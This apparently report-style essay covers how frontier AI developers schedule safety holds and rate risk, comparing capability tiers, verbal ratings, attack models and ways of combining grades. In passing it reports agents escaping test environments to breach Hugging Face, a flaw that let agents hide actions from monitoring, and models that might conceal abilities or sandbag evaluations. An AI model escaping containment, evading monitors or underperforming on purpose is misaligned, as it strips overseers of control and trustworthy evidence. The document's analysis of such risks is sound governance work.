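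Some of the time that safety measures take is predictable and should be in the plan from the start. OpenAI estimated that using models to monitor inference (the running of models) increased the computing required by roughly 20 per cent. If the monitors use chips from the same fixed pool, a 50-day job that consists entirely of inference will take 60 days. The extra ten days should be planned for, not counted as a delay.

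### How a schedule score rewards skipping tests

Suppose a developer has promised a model to a customer on a fixed date. The full set of safety tests has a 40 per cent chance of revealing a fault that would take a month to fix. On the council's sample scales, the risk of missing the date has a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 5, so it scores 15. If the manager skips the tests, the chance of missing the date falls to 5 per cent, which lowers the likelihood to 1 and the score to 5.

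The fault is equally likely to exist in both plans, but the manager who doesn't look for it cuts the schedule risk score by two-thirds. Kingston and Howard tell teams to assess safety risks too, but their sample impact scale has columns only for cost, schedule, quality and reputation. A team that copied the scale without adding a column for harm to people would have no rating of that harm to weigh against the lower schedule score.

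A manager who expects a rival to treat a pause as a sign of weakness has another reason not to find the fault. Axios covered the August pause under the headline *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and reported Anthropic's claim that its own guardrails prevent the behaviour that might require such a pause.

### Planned hold points

One remedy is to build into the plan hold points, at which work stops until a named person accepts the evidence that it is safe to continue. The plan sets aside days for these holds, and using those days doesn't count as slippage.

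Suppose the plan allows 70 days for engineering and 30 for holds, so the developer promises the model for day 100.

| | Planned | Used | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering work | 70 days | 75 days | 5 days |
| Safety holds | 30 days | 20 days | None |
| Release | Day 100 | Day 95 | None |

The manager has to explain the five days of engineering delay but is not penalised for using 20 days to fix a fault that the tests revealed. The holds are excluded only from the judgement of the manager's performance. The forecast still has to include them, because customers and suppliers need to know when the model will arrive.

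OpenAI has moved towards such a system. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it can move from research to internal use and from there to release. The company acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases. For Astra, it also introduced a compulsory alignment test before wider internal use. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

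*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how this would work. Several senior managers would review the documents, and each could veto the run. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. The managers responsible for training would also answer for the safety documents in their performance reviews, which gives them a personal reason to take the tests seriously.

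Approvals take time, and the calculation for parallel tasks applies when several are needed. If four managers each have a 90 per cent chance of deciding by the planned day, and their delays are independent, there is only a 66 per cent chance that all four will have decided by then. The allowance should cover this delay, or the reviewers will be under pressure even before they find a problem.

Hold points have weaknesses that careful planning can't remove. A team that is behind on engineering can call the lost time a safety hold, so whoever stops the work should record the reason that day, before anyone knows how long the stop will last. The allowance can also turn into a limit. On day 29 of a 30-day allowance, the manager has nearly the same reason to hurry as under the old scheme. Days beyond the allowance should therefore stay in the safety row and be reported to someone senior to the manager,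 who can move the release date.

Reviewers may also approve everything. If they have passed forty consecutive runs without asking for a change, the runs may all have been safe or the reviews may be a formality. Outside reviewers can help determine which is true if they can test fixes as well as find flaws. In a 2026 pilot review, METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

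Planners also cannot choose when an incident happens. The September pause was unscheduled and began when a model reached the internet. A reserve of unassigned days can cover a short pause like this, but a developer that has promised every spare day to customers will have to either break one of those promises or restart before finishing the repairs.

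## Rating safety risk

Before anyone can lift a safety hold, someone has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. Frontier developers use graded scales for this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly grade what a model can do. Anthropic does too, but it also rates the chance of a catastrophe once its safeguards are in place.

### Levels of ability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each dangerous ability the company tracks. A "High" model could strengthen existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could create new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders,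 who decide under the oversight of a board committee.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical. OpenAI said that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model. Its top cyber tier describes much the same ability as Critical. But the framework counts a harm as severe if it causes at least 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and the two documents' dollar thresholds differ at least a hundredfold. OpenAI acknowledges that the documents may define catastrophe differently. A reader who sees only "Tier 3" or "Critical" can't tell which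 definition applies.

Tier 2 of the biological anchors compares the model's help for novices with the tools available in 2021, a fixed baseline that avoids the main weakness of marginal ratings. However, the anchors have no obvious tier for a model that greatly speeds up an expert's work on a known threat. Tier 1 includes models that lower barriers for experts, Tier 2 concerns novices and known threats, and the part of Tier 3 about experts concerns novel threats.

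Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 if it can help make novel ones that could do far more damage. For models past CB-1, the company uses classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its framework, each is a level of ability at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Staff run early-warning tests with an alert threshold set below each critical level to give them time to prepare.

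The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, published a framework in 2025 that comes closer to rating risk. It uses a yellow line as an early warning and a red line to mark an intolerable outcome. Assessors are supposed to consider the model's ability, the setting in which people use it, and the likely source of the threat. In the laboratory's first round of tests, in July 2025, every model fell in the green or yellow zone. Such tests mostly show how a model responds to prompts, so there is less evidence about settings and attackers.

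| Scheme | Object of the grade | Main evidence | Who decides | Effect of a higher grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High, Critical | Ability | Automated tests, expert attacks on the model, outside evaluations | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Safeguards before release; at Critical, during development too |
| Anthropic: CB-1, CB-2 | Ability to help make known or novel weapons | Tests and expert judgement | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Classifiers and tighter security |
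| Anthropic: "very low", "low" | Residual risk of catastrophe | A written argument from tests, monitoring and past models | The same two officers, with some outside review | Disclosure and a case for continuing; no automatic stop |
| Google DeepMind: critical capability levels | Ability | Early-warning tests | Google's internal governance bodies | Tighter security, and a safety case before release |
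| Shanghai AI Laboratory: green, yellow, red | Ability, setting and source of threat | Tests compared with the two lines | The developer that adopts the framework | Yellow: controlled release; red: suspension |

These schemes keep changing. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). By November, it was describing reviews to determine at each stage whether all the protections together are sufficient for a model's abilities and access. Such reviews assess residual risk, even though High and Critical remain levels of ability.

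### Verbal ratings and the claims beneath them

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a trial of the company's verbal ratings. It reported a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own, against the company's intentions, and contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. An internal team and METR each reviewed the work.

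In June 2026, Anthropic still rated alignment risk "very low" for its Mythos 5 model, and in July it gave Claude Opus 5 the same rating. It raised the rating in its August risk report, which covered four kinds of threat, and rated Opus 5.5 "low" in September. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that two of the four ratings rose but neither went above "low". Anthropic kept its rating for AI-automated research at "low" but was less confident in it, because models had reached the top of the company's best tests.

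Risk can also change within a grade. In another assessment, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for" earlier models. The added phrase indicates that the risk rose but not by how much, so it might have risen by a tenth or become ten times larger.

The grades rest on chains of claims. For misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight. One is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely", and another is that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If "very unlikely" means 1 to 10 per cent and "somewhat likely" means 50 to 70 per cent, the chance that such misalignment exists and that nothing would stop the harm is between 0.3 per cent (0.01 × 0.3) and 5 per cent (0.1 × 0.5).

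These percentages are invented, and the risk of catastrophe would be lower because a misaligned model might never attempt anything on that scale. But the top of the range is about 17 times the bottom, and two careful readers could choose opposite ends.

The claims also depend on one another. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. If that is wrong, a model could more easily hide misalignment from the tests and get past the monitoring, which would weaken the other two claims. Anthropic lists this as a limitation, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also includes a review by Claude, which may catch errors in the argument but is not independent.

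Outsiders disagree about which claims matter most. Anthropic argued in April that tests would probably have detected coherent misalignment in its Mythos Preview model. A Redwood Research post discussing that argument is reassured for a different reason, which is that models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever the tests find. If Redwood is right, the low rating depends little on the alignment tests and will lose its main support as models become more capable. According to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR took a similar view of the August report, questioning the method but agreeing that the risk was low.

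The consequences of a worse rating are less clear. The same post quotes the critic Nathan Calvin as saying that Anthropic's current policy abandons its unilateral commitment to slow or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive, says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. That leaves the company to judge what level of risk would be too high.

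### One threshold, two answers

Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how much a rating can depend on whether it covers a single model or a company's overall progress. The threshold is met if AI is doubling the pace at which AI abilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. The company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had seen current models do. A day earlier, it had written in its document on the newly released Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

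Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is a rating of a model and the other is a rating of the direction of the company's research. The rating of the research direction matters more when assessing a whole programme. A developer that waited for a released model to cross the threshold would recognise the risk late, since staff may use stronger models internally for months before release.

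Waiting is even riskier if the measurements lag. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports Anthropic's admission that it has not always noticed a large acceleration immediately and might miss one in future. Rating the threshold on expectations gives earlier warning but gives up evidence that outsiders can check.

### Why a capability threshold is not a risk rating

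Suppose two developers have models with the same hacking ability, both past the same threshold. One gives access to 1,000 vetted security staff and the other to ten million members of the public. If one person in 100,000 in each group would attempt a serious attack in a given year, the first developer can expect one attempt a century and the second 100 a year. If the second developer's safeguards stop 95 per cent of those attempts, five a year still get past them. That is 500 times the rate the first developer would expect with no safeguards.

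The threshold leaves out who has access, how often and how persistently they try, and how well the safeguards hold. If a filter blocks 99 per cent of attempts and one attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and developers can ban accounts, but a block rate alone is little help in estimating whether a determined person will succeed.

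A change in safeguards can change a risk even when a model's abilities stay the same. According to the blog post on the August report, Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers and revised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons. A grade based only on CB-1 would not have changed, because the models had the same abilities as before.

Developers can collect evidence about safeguards too. Anthropic offers rewards to people who find ways round its classifiers for biological weapons. The company reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it has built an automated system for finding such weaknesses and compared it with the rewards programmes it ran between April and September 2026. It aimed for the system to match or outdo all the participants combined, and marked the goal as completed in October. This is better evidence than a promise that the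 safeguards are strong, but it compares two ways of finding weaknesses and does not show how often a real attacker would find one.

In *Risk Tiers*, a memo from an expert meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) argue that assessors should consider users' abilities and the wider threat as well as their tests of the model. They also want developers to rate a released model again when the world around it changes. A skilled new criminal group or a new way to bypass safeguards could move an unchanged model into a higher tier.

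### The case for grading ability

Developers have good reason to assess a model's abilities first, because they can test them. For example, they can give a model a hundred hacking tasks before release and count how many it completes. They can't run a similar test to find out how many attacks terrorists would carry out with it. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, especially for frontier models. Caputo and colleagues think governments are better placed than AI companies to estimate what malicious groups can do.

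A developer can also apply an ability threshold before anyone has suffered harm, whereas it could not get a reliable count of AI-assisted biological attacks until attacks had happened. Such a threshold also fits the NASA handbook's advice to assume that any credible attempt at misuse will take place.

All this supports using thresholds to decide when safeguards must be ready, but it gives less support to claims that a model is safe because it falls below one. OpenAI treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since better tools or prompts may draw out more. Caputo and colleagues make the same point and add that abilities can be "jagged", so a model may fail the tested tasks but succeed at an untested one that is just as dangerous.

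Loss of control is harder to rate. One condition for OpenAI's Tier 2 is that a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. At Tier 3, monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion. A model with these abilities could hide them and test as Tier 1, so a low result may mean either that the model lacks the abilities or that it concealed them. Assessors can reduce this doubt by asking a model to hide something and checking whether monitors notice, but the model could underperform on that test too. OpenAI reasonably calls most of these tiers exploratory.

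In late November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies share capability thresholds and prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news article, reports that the company wants to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. For the first threshold, the proof would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

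Perplexity can be measured exactly, but it is only distantly related to harm. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A shared threshold would need a shared set of texts and a tester all the companies accept. The useful part of the proposal is that it pairs each level with evidence about safeguards.

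### What the EU Code accepts

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It asks them to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, which goes beyond a capability threshold. But it lets them choose from formats that carry very different amounts of information:

- a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical"
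- a pair of words in a matrix, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact
- a pair of numerical ranges, such as a percentage range by a range of damage in euros

A developer can satisfy the Code's format by rating a risk "moderate". Rating likelihood and severity separately is more useful, because "moderate" could mean a frequent nuisance or a rare disaster, and these need different safeguards. Numerical ranges are the easiest to check later, if the developer has grounds for them.

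The Code also requires tiers defined by ability, and a safety margin. The margin has no fixed size, but it has to allow for abilities that grow after the assessment, errors in the assessment, and safeguards that people bypass or disable.

OpenAI builds in a margin by treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company can't rule it out, even without direct evidence. This is the rule that an unknown counts as high, and it protects against underestimating a model's ability. It protects less against the third kind of uncertainty. Suppose a developer sets a threshold at 60 per cent on a hacking test but acts at 45 per cent, which covers a model that gains up to 15 points from better tools. If the developer believed a classifier would stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests and it actually stops 90 per cent, ten times as many get through as expected, and the margin on the hacking test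 doesn't protect against that.

The two margins need separate evidence. Caputo and colleagues want margins to depend on the measurement error in each field and to be larger in higher tiers. A developer could begin with its own record. If later testing raised the scores of its last three models by 5, 12 and 20 points, a margin of 15 would have been too small for one of them. For safeguards, it could compare the block rate it estimated before each release with the rate outside attackers later found.

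OpenAI also says that it records why it considers a risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. This requirement is valuable because later events can then contradict the grade.

### Words or numbers

The Oxford memo recommends that assessors use quantitative tiers where they can, scenarios where the error bars would be unacceptably wide, and tiers of ability where neither works. Frontier developers mostly begin with tiers of ability.

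Caputo and colleagues define a quantitative tier as a stated chance of a stated harm. In their illustration, an 85 per cent chance of a relatively insignificant harm and a 1 per cent chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while chances of 95 per cent and 5 per cent, respectively, might both be unacceptable. Tiers like these let an assessor compare a safeguard that makes harm less likely with one that makes it less severe. They also let a developer work to a risk budget by choosing the cheapest safeguards that bring the total risk below an agreed limit.

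The budget depends on figures for the effect of each safeguard, and few exist. The memo's example of a technique that reduces successful misuse by 10 per cent for $500,000 uses arbitrary numbers. Caputo and colleagues accept that a regulator might do better to require particular safeguards while the science is young, above all security against model theft.

They think numerical estimates work best for cyberattacks, because organisations already report incidents and attackers will probably exploit weak systems before strong ones, so early, smaller losses would help correct the estimates. They concede that the severity of loss of control is hard to estimate because the range of outcomes is so wide. An assessor would instead describe a set of harmful scenarios, with a top tier for a scenario that occurs in full and a lower tier for one that occurs in part. But some disasters may have no recognisable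 partial form. For example, a model that behaves well until it can act without being stopped would stay in the lowest tier until that point.

Anna Katariina Wisakanto, a co-author of the memo, has worked with colleagues to adapt the probabilistic methods of the nuclear and aerospace industries. Assessors using their approach trace causal pathways from a feature of an AI system, such as its knowledge or its access to tools, to a harm in society. They then place the likelihood and severity of the harm in bands. The bands lose detail, as in any risk matrix, but the pathway is written down, so a critic can point to the step that looks wrong.

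OpenAI has chosen a structured argument over a calculation and treats full safety cases as a goal. It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

Someone has to decide how much risk is too much, whatever form the estimate takes. Caputo and colleagues want governments and the public to decide, rather than the companies. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei now proposes something similar: a law requiring risk assessments before developers train frontier models or use them internally, with regulators able to block work whose risks are unacceptable. Those regulators would need a written definition of "unacceptable", which ratings like "Critical" and "low" don't provide.

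### One attack model and its numbers

Malcolm Murray, another co-author of the Oxford memo, and his colleagues have gone furthest in quantifying misuse risk. In 2025, they published nine models of cyberattacks. Each divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.

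Few of these inputs come from direct measurement. The researchers gave experts a model's scores on tests of hacking ability and asked what those scores implied for each input. They surveyed human experts in a Delphi study and also had language models play the part of experts. A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the answers into one range for the harm done with help from AI and another for the harm done without it.

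Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year at an attack with four steps, and each step succeeds half the time. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. That gives 125 successful attacks a year, and if each causes a loss of $200,000, the yearly loss is $25 million. If AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts per group to 30 and the success rate of each step to 60 per cent, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.6⁴, or about 13 per cent, and the yearly loss rises to about $93 million.

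Most of the second figure comes from guesses, so it is less exact than it looks. If the experts put each step at 50 per cent, the loss would be $45 million, and if they put it at 70 per cent, it would be about $173 million. A disagreement of ten points either way changes the result almost fourfold because the error is multiplied in at each of the four steps.

A simulation turns such disagreement into a range. As with task durations, the range is too narrow if the simulation treats shared errors as independent. Shared errors are likely here because the same experts read the same test scores and may overestimate what those scores mean for real attacks.

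So the model moves much of the false precision into the expert estimates. It still improves on a bare "medium" because a reader can change one input and see how the result changes, and a security team can learn which step to defend first. Its comparisons are also more reliable than its totals. If the damage per attack were $2 million instead of $200,000, the yearly losses with and without AI would both be ten times larger, but AI would still multiply the loss by 3.7.

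The multiplier depends on inferring a criminal's chance of success from an AI model's test score, which is the step with the weakest evidence. It also depends on tests hard enough to separate AI models, because the calculation treats any two that reach the top score as equally dangerous, however much they differ. The most defensible use of these risk models at present is to compare safeguards, or an AI model with its predecessor. They are not reliable enough for a regulator to treat the $93 million as a forecast.

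### What the 2026 breaches say about earlier grades

None of the known breaches came near the catastrophes that the ratings describe. A model broke into some companies' systems during tests, but these incidents do not prove that ratings such as "very low" for mass casualties were wrong.

These events are evidence about the safeguards on which the grades rested. OpenAI's May framework listed among its security measures running models in closed environments that restricted outward connections by default. Two months later, OpenAI's agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. By November, OpenAI had concluded that it should not rely on such environments alone and that frontier training should have no live internet access.

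The framework's scope may also have mattered. It applied to models that OpenAI had released and only in some cases to internal ones, while the incident mainly involved an internal research model. A programme that rates every product can still leave its internal models unrated.

A breach can change a risk without changing its grade. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a developer's containment is strong, with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, and a 10 per cent chance that it is weak, with a 50 per cent chance of failing in a year. The overall chance of failure is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5.9 per cent. If the containment then fails, the chance that it was weak all along rises, by Bayes' rule, to 0.05/0.059, or about 85 per cent. If nobody repairs it, the chance of failure in the next year becomes about 42 per cent.

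If one failure in a thousand led to a catastrophe, the yearly risk would rise from about 1 in 17,000 to about 1 in 2,400. On a scale where anything below 1 in 1,000 is "very low", both risks would get the same grade despite the sevenfold increase. Repairs would lower the figure again, but only to the extent that someone has tested them.

When Anthropic rated Mythos 5's risk "very low" in June, nobody at the company had noticed that Claude models had broken into a real system during a test in April. The classifier gap also went unnoticed for most of a year. In both cases, the assessors could honestly have reported no sign of trouble. A clean record should count for less when a developer takes months to find its failures. Assessors could include in a rating how long each failure took to discover.

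That may be part of why the grade later rose to "low", though the order of events doesn't prove it, and capability was also increasing. OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be Critical as reasons for strengthening its safeguards in August. When a model becomes more capable just as confidence in containment falls, both changes raise the risk, but a capability level reflects only the gain in capability.

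The number of failures is disputed. California is suing OpenAI, and the state's attorney general has called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is an allegation, and an assessor would need to know what counted as an incident before using the figure. Mathur also reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a figure that needs the same caution. It suggests that earlier confidence in those systems was too high, but it does not show how many of the flaws a model or a thief could have used.

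Outside assessors may now supply some of the missing evidence. ITPro reports that Apollo Research, one of four organisations with new access to OpenAI, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Their findings will be directly relevant to claims such as "likely to be mitigated", which a test of hacking skill can't settle.

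An assessor who has to issue a rating before the relevant findings arrive can write the underlying assumptions next to it. For an internal research model, the entry might read "Low, provided that the test environment has no route to the internet, monitors cover every run, and staff review alerts within a day." A person can check each of these conditions. If one fails, the rating lapses that day, and the model loses any access that depended on the rating until someone rates it again.

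## Combining the grades and testing them

A rating such as "low, provided that monitors cover every run" describes one risk. The executive who approves a training run has to act on many ratings at once, and the decision can depend on how the ratings are combined. The invented programme below illustrates this using the grid of three sources and three kinds of risk.

### The facts and the nine grades

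A developer wants to train a model that can do office work for a week without supervision. On 1 March, its chief executive must decide whether training can start on 1 April.

| Fact | Detail |
|---|---|
| Planned run | 60,000 chips for 100 days, or 6 million chip-days |
| Largest successful run | 2 million chip-days, an extrapolation distance of 3 |
| New element | A training method for week-long tasks, which worked in one trial of 1 million chip-days, a distance of 6 |
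| Spare time | 30 days before the date that customers expect |
| Outside organisations | A cloud company and an evaluator, each with a contracted substitute |

Before anyone assigns a grade, the chief executive writes down the consequences of the grades. A high technical grade means a larger trial first, and a high schedule grade means a later delivery date. A high or unknown safety grade means training doesn't start.

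The assessor sets the technical grades using the guidelines proposed earlier for novelty, interfaces and participants, and takes the worst answer as the grade. For schedule risk, the assessor takes the longest past delay from the same source. The grade is low if that delay would use less than half the spare days, medium if it would use between half and all of them, and high if it would exceed them.

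All three safety cells concern serious damage to outside systems, so their anchors describe the protection against it. "Low" means outside testers found no gap. "Medium" means they found one and the organisation responsible says it has fixed it. "High" means a known gap is still open, and "unknown" means nobody has tested.

High confidence means staff checked the fact on this programme. Medium confidence means they rely on several earlier cases or on a partner's own account. Low confidence means they rely on only one or two cases.

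| Cell | Grade | Evidence | Confidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty, technical | Medium | One new method; largest distance 6; a failure would show after 20% of the computing; four days' training to repeat | Low | Head of research |
| Interfaces, technical | Low | All the chips ran the training software for ten days; engineers test the links before every start; alarms sound before any data loss; two backups | High | Head of infrastructure |
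| Key participants, technical | Low | The chips are in place, and the cloud company has a substitute | High | Head of purchasing |
| Novelty, schedule | Medium | The last two runs finished 12 and 25 days late | Low | Programme manager |
| Interfaces, schedule | Low | In four runs, the safeguards team handed over at most 6 days late | Medium | Head of safeguards |
| Key participants, schedule | Low | The evaluator's last three reports came at most 8 days late | Medium | Head of testing |
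| Novelty, safety | **Unknown** | Tests for dangerous abilities cover tasks of up to a day, not a week | None | Head of testing |
| Interfaces, safety | **Unknown** | Nobody has tested whether a model could reach the internet through the server that supplies its software | None | Head of security |
| Key participants, safety | Medium | Auditors found a weakness in the evaluator's log-ins, and the evaluator reports a repair | Medium | Head of purchasing |

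The owner has to act on the grade and report any change in the evidence. British defence projects also specify who may accept a serious risk. *Risk Estimation* (2021), part of the projects' ASEMS safety guidance, requires agreement at two-star level (major-general) before an operator takes on a highest-class risk that nobody can feasibly reduce.

Each unknown cell needs a specific test. The head of security can try to escape through the server in two days, but week-long ability tests on the trial model will take six weeks, so the chief executive can't approve a start before 12 April.

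### Three rules and three answers

To combine the grades, the assessor scores low as 1, medium as 2, and high or unknown as 3. A total below 1.5 counts as low, and a total of 2.5 or more counts as high.

| Rule | Calculation | Programme's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Worst grade | Highest of the nine scores = 3 | High |
| Average | 16/9 = 1.78 | Medium |
| Weighted sum: technical 50%, schedule 40%, safety 10% | 0.5 × 1.33 + 0.4 × 1.33 + 0.1 × 2.67 = 1.47 | Low |

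A programme office might choose these weights in good faith, because most of the loss from a safety failure would fall on outsiders. Changing the weights has limited benefit. The programme is rated low if safety has a weight below 12.5 per cent, and high only if that weight is at least 87.5 per cent. Any weight in between gives "medium", even though the chief executive's rule forbids training to start.

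Published schemes for rating AI systems involve the same choice. *AURA* (2025), a scheme for AI agents, gives an example in which universal factors carry 50 per cent of the weight, factors specific to a field carry 40 per cent, and the unique risks of an action carry 10 per cent. On a scale from 1 to 3, raising every unique risk from lowest to highest would add only 0.2 to the total.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) averages up to twelve scores from 1 to 3 and, as a sensible precaution, also uses the highest score in setting the final tier. It leaves out any dimension that doesn't apply to the agent, which is reasonable as long as nobody treats "unknown" as "doesn't apply". Leaving out the two unknown cells here would lower the average from 1.78 to 1.43 (10/7) and move the programme from medium to low.

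Even a "worst-case" score may contain an average. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), designed for the EU's Code of Practice, offers a setting that takes a model's lowest safety score on each test item and averages those minimums across a group of items. If the minimums are 90, 90 and 0, the result is 60.

The dashboard also lets users combine a safety score *s* with a capability score *c*, using the formula *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*. For a model with a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 60, the result is 90 when the weight *w* is 0, 60 when it is 0.5 and 40 when it is 1. The adjustable weight works well for its intended use, exploring how much capability matters. But two people could report very different scores for the same model by choosing different weights, so a score from such a tool should be reported with its weight.

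The worst-grade rule gives the right answer for this programme, but it has two faults. It gives the same result for one high cell as for nine, so it can't show whether a programme is improving. It can also be too lenient when losses add up. The three schedule cells are graded medium, low and low, but they share the same 30 spare days. If the worst past delays happened one after another, they would take 25 + 6 + 8 = 39 days, and the developer would miss its date by nine days with no high grade on the sheet. Three such delays in one programme may be unlikely, but the manager can see the problem only by adding up the days.

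### What an average leaves out

In a simpler programme, all nine cells might be graded medium, each with a 10 per cent chance of serious failure. The average grade would be medium regardless of how the failures are related, but the chance of at least one failure would vary widely depending on that relationship.

| How the failures are related | Chance of at least one | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
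| All nine happen together or not at all | 10% | Medium |
| They are independent | 1 − 0.9⁹ = 61% | Medium |
| No two ever happen together | 90% | Medium |

The 10 per cent case isn't necessarily the safest. The expected number of failures is 0.9 in every row, but in the first row the failures all happen together, and a developer might recover from one failure but not from nine.

With safeguards, independence has the opposite effect, as in the earlier example of the shared settings file, because harm requires all of them to fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare the weaknesses of seven methods of making AI systems behave as intended. They check each against seven conditions that could defeat it, such as a model that learns early in training to feign good behaviour. Training on ratings from an AI and training a strong model on a weaker one's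 answers are vulnerable to the same six conditions. Training on human ratings is vulnerable to five of those six. Having two AIs debate in front of a judge and directly altering a model's internal representations share only one weakness. A developer that wants a second layer of protection would therefore gain more from a different kind of method than from another form of feedback.

Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it highly exploratory. Their text and table are inconsistent about whether deception and collusion threaten one of the methods, which builds up a model by splitting tasks into easier ones. The analysis supports the suspicion that today's common methods fail together, but it can't provide a correlation to use in a formula.

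In the invented programme, the assessor can look for shared causes by listing the servers, teams and suppliers behind each grade. The head of testing owns two cells and the head of purchasing owns two others, so one overworked manager could weaken two cells at once. If the server that supplies the model's software also serves the monitoring system, an escape and a missed alarm could have the same cause.

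Some dangers arise only from a combination of features. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends examining a system's features in pairs, and gives the example of a model that combines advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access. Together, these could enable a sophisticated attack that would be impossible if any one were missing. No rule that adds or compares separate grades can detect such a danger. Nine cells form 36 pairs, which a team could discuss in an afternoon, but pairs alone may not be enough, since the example involves three features.

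### Why the three columns should stay separate

Research offers little support for combining the grades into a single total. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers' safety frameworks tend to have them decide on one risk at a time, and often omit or only imply how to judge the risks together. They say it is especially unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) warns that even for one kind of risk, combining several measures into a summary, which it compares to a course grade, may hide critical information.

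A single total also lets gains for some people offset losses for others who have not agreed to the trade. Suppose the developer lowers technical and schedule novelty from medium to low by running a larger trial and adding spare days. Meanwhile, the auditors discover that the evaluator never repaired its log-ins, which raises that safety cell from medium to high. The developer and its customers are better off and the average improves from 1.78 to 1.67, but the people whom a stolen model could harm are worse off.

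Engineers sometimes accept an increase in one risk if they reduce another by at least as much. Ziosi and colleagues mention this principle under the name "globally at least equivalent". It is easiest to defend when the same people bear both risks and both losses are measured in the same unit, such as deaths per year. Neither condition holds when a developer weighs a week's delay against a break-in at someone else's company.

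A total has some merit, because managers have limited money and must choose between a test that protects the schedule and one that protects the public. But they can make that choice openly without one, by setting a limit for safety first and then spending the remaining money on the other two columns. If the limit is too expensive, someone has to argue for changing it and sign the decision.

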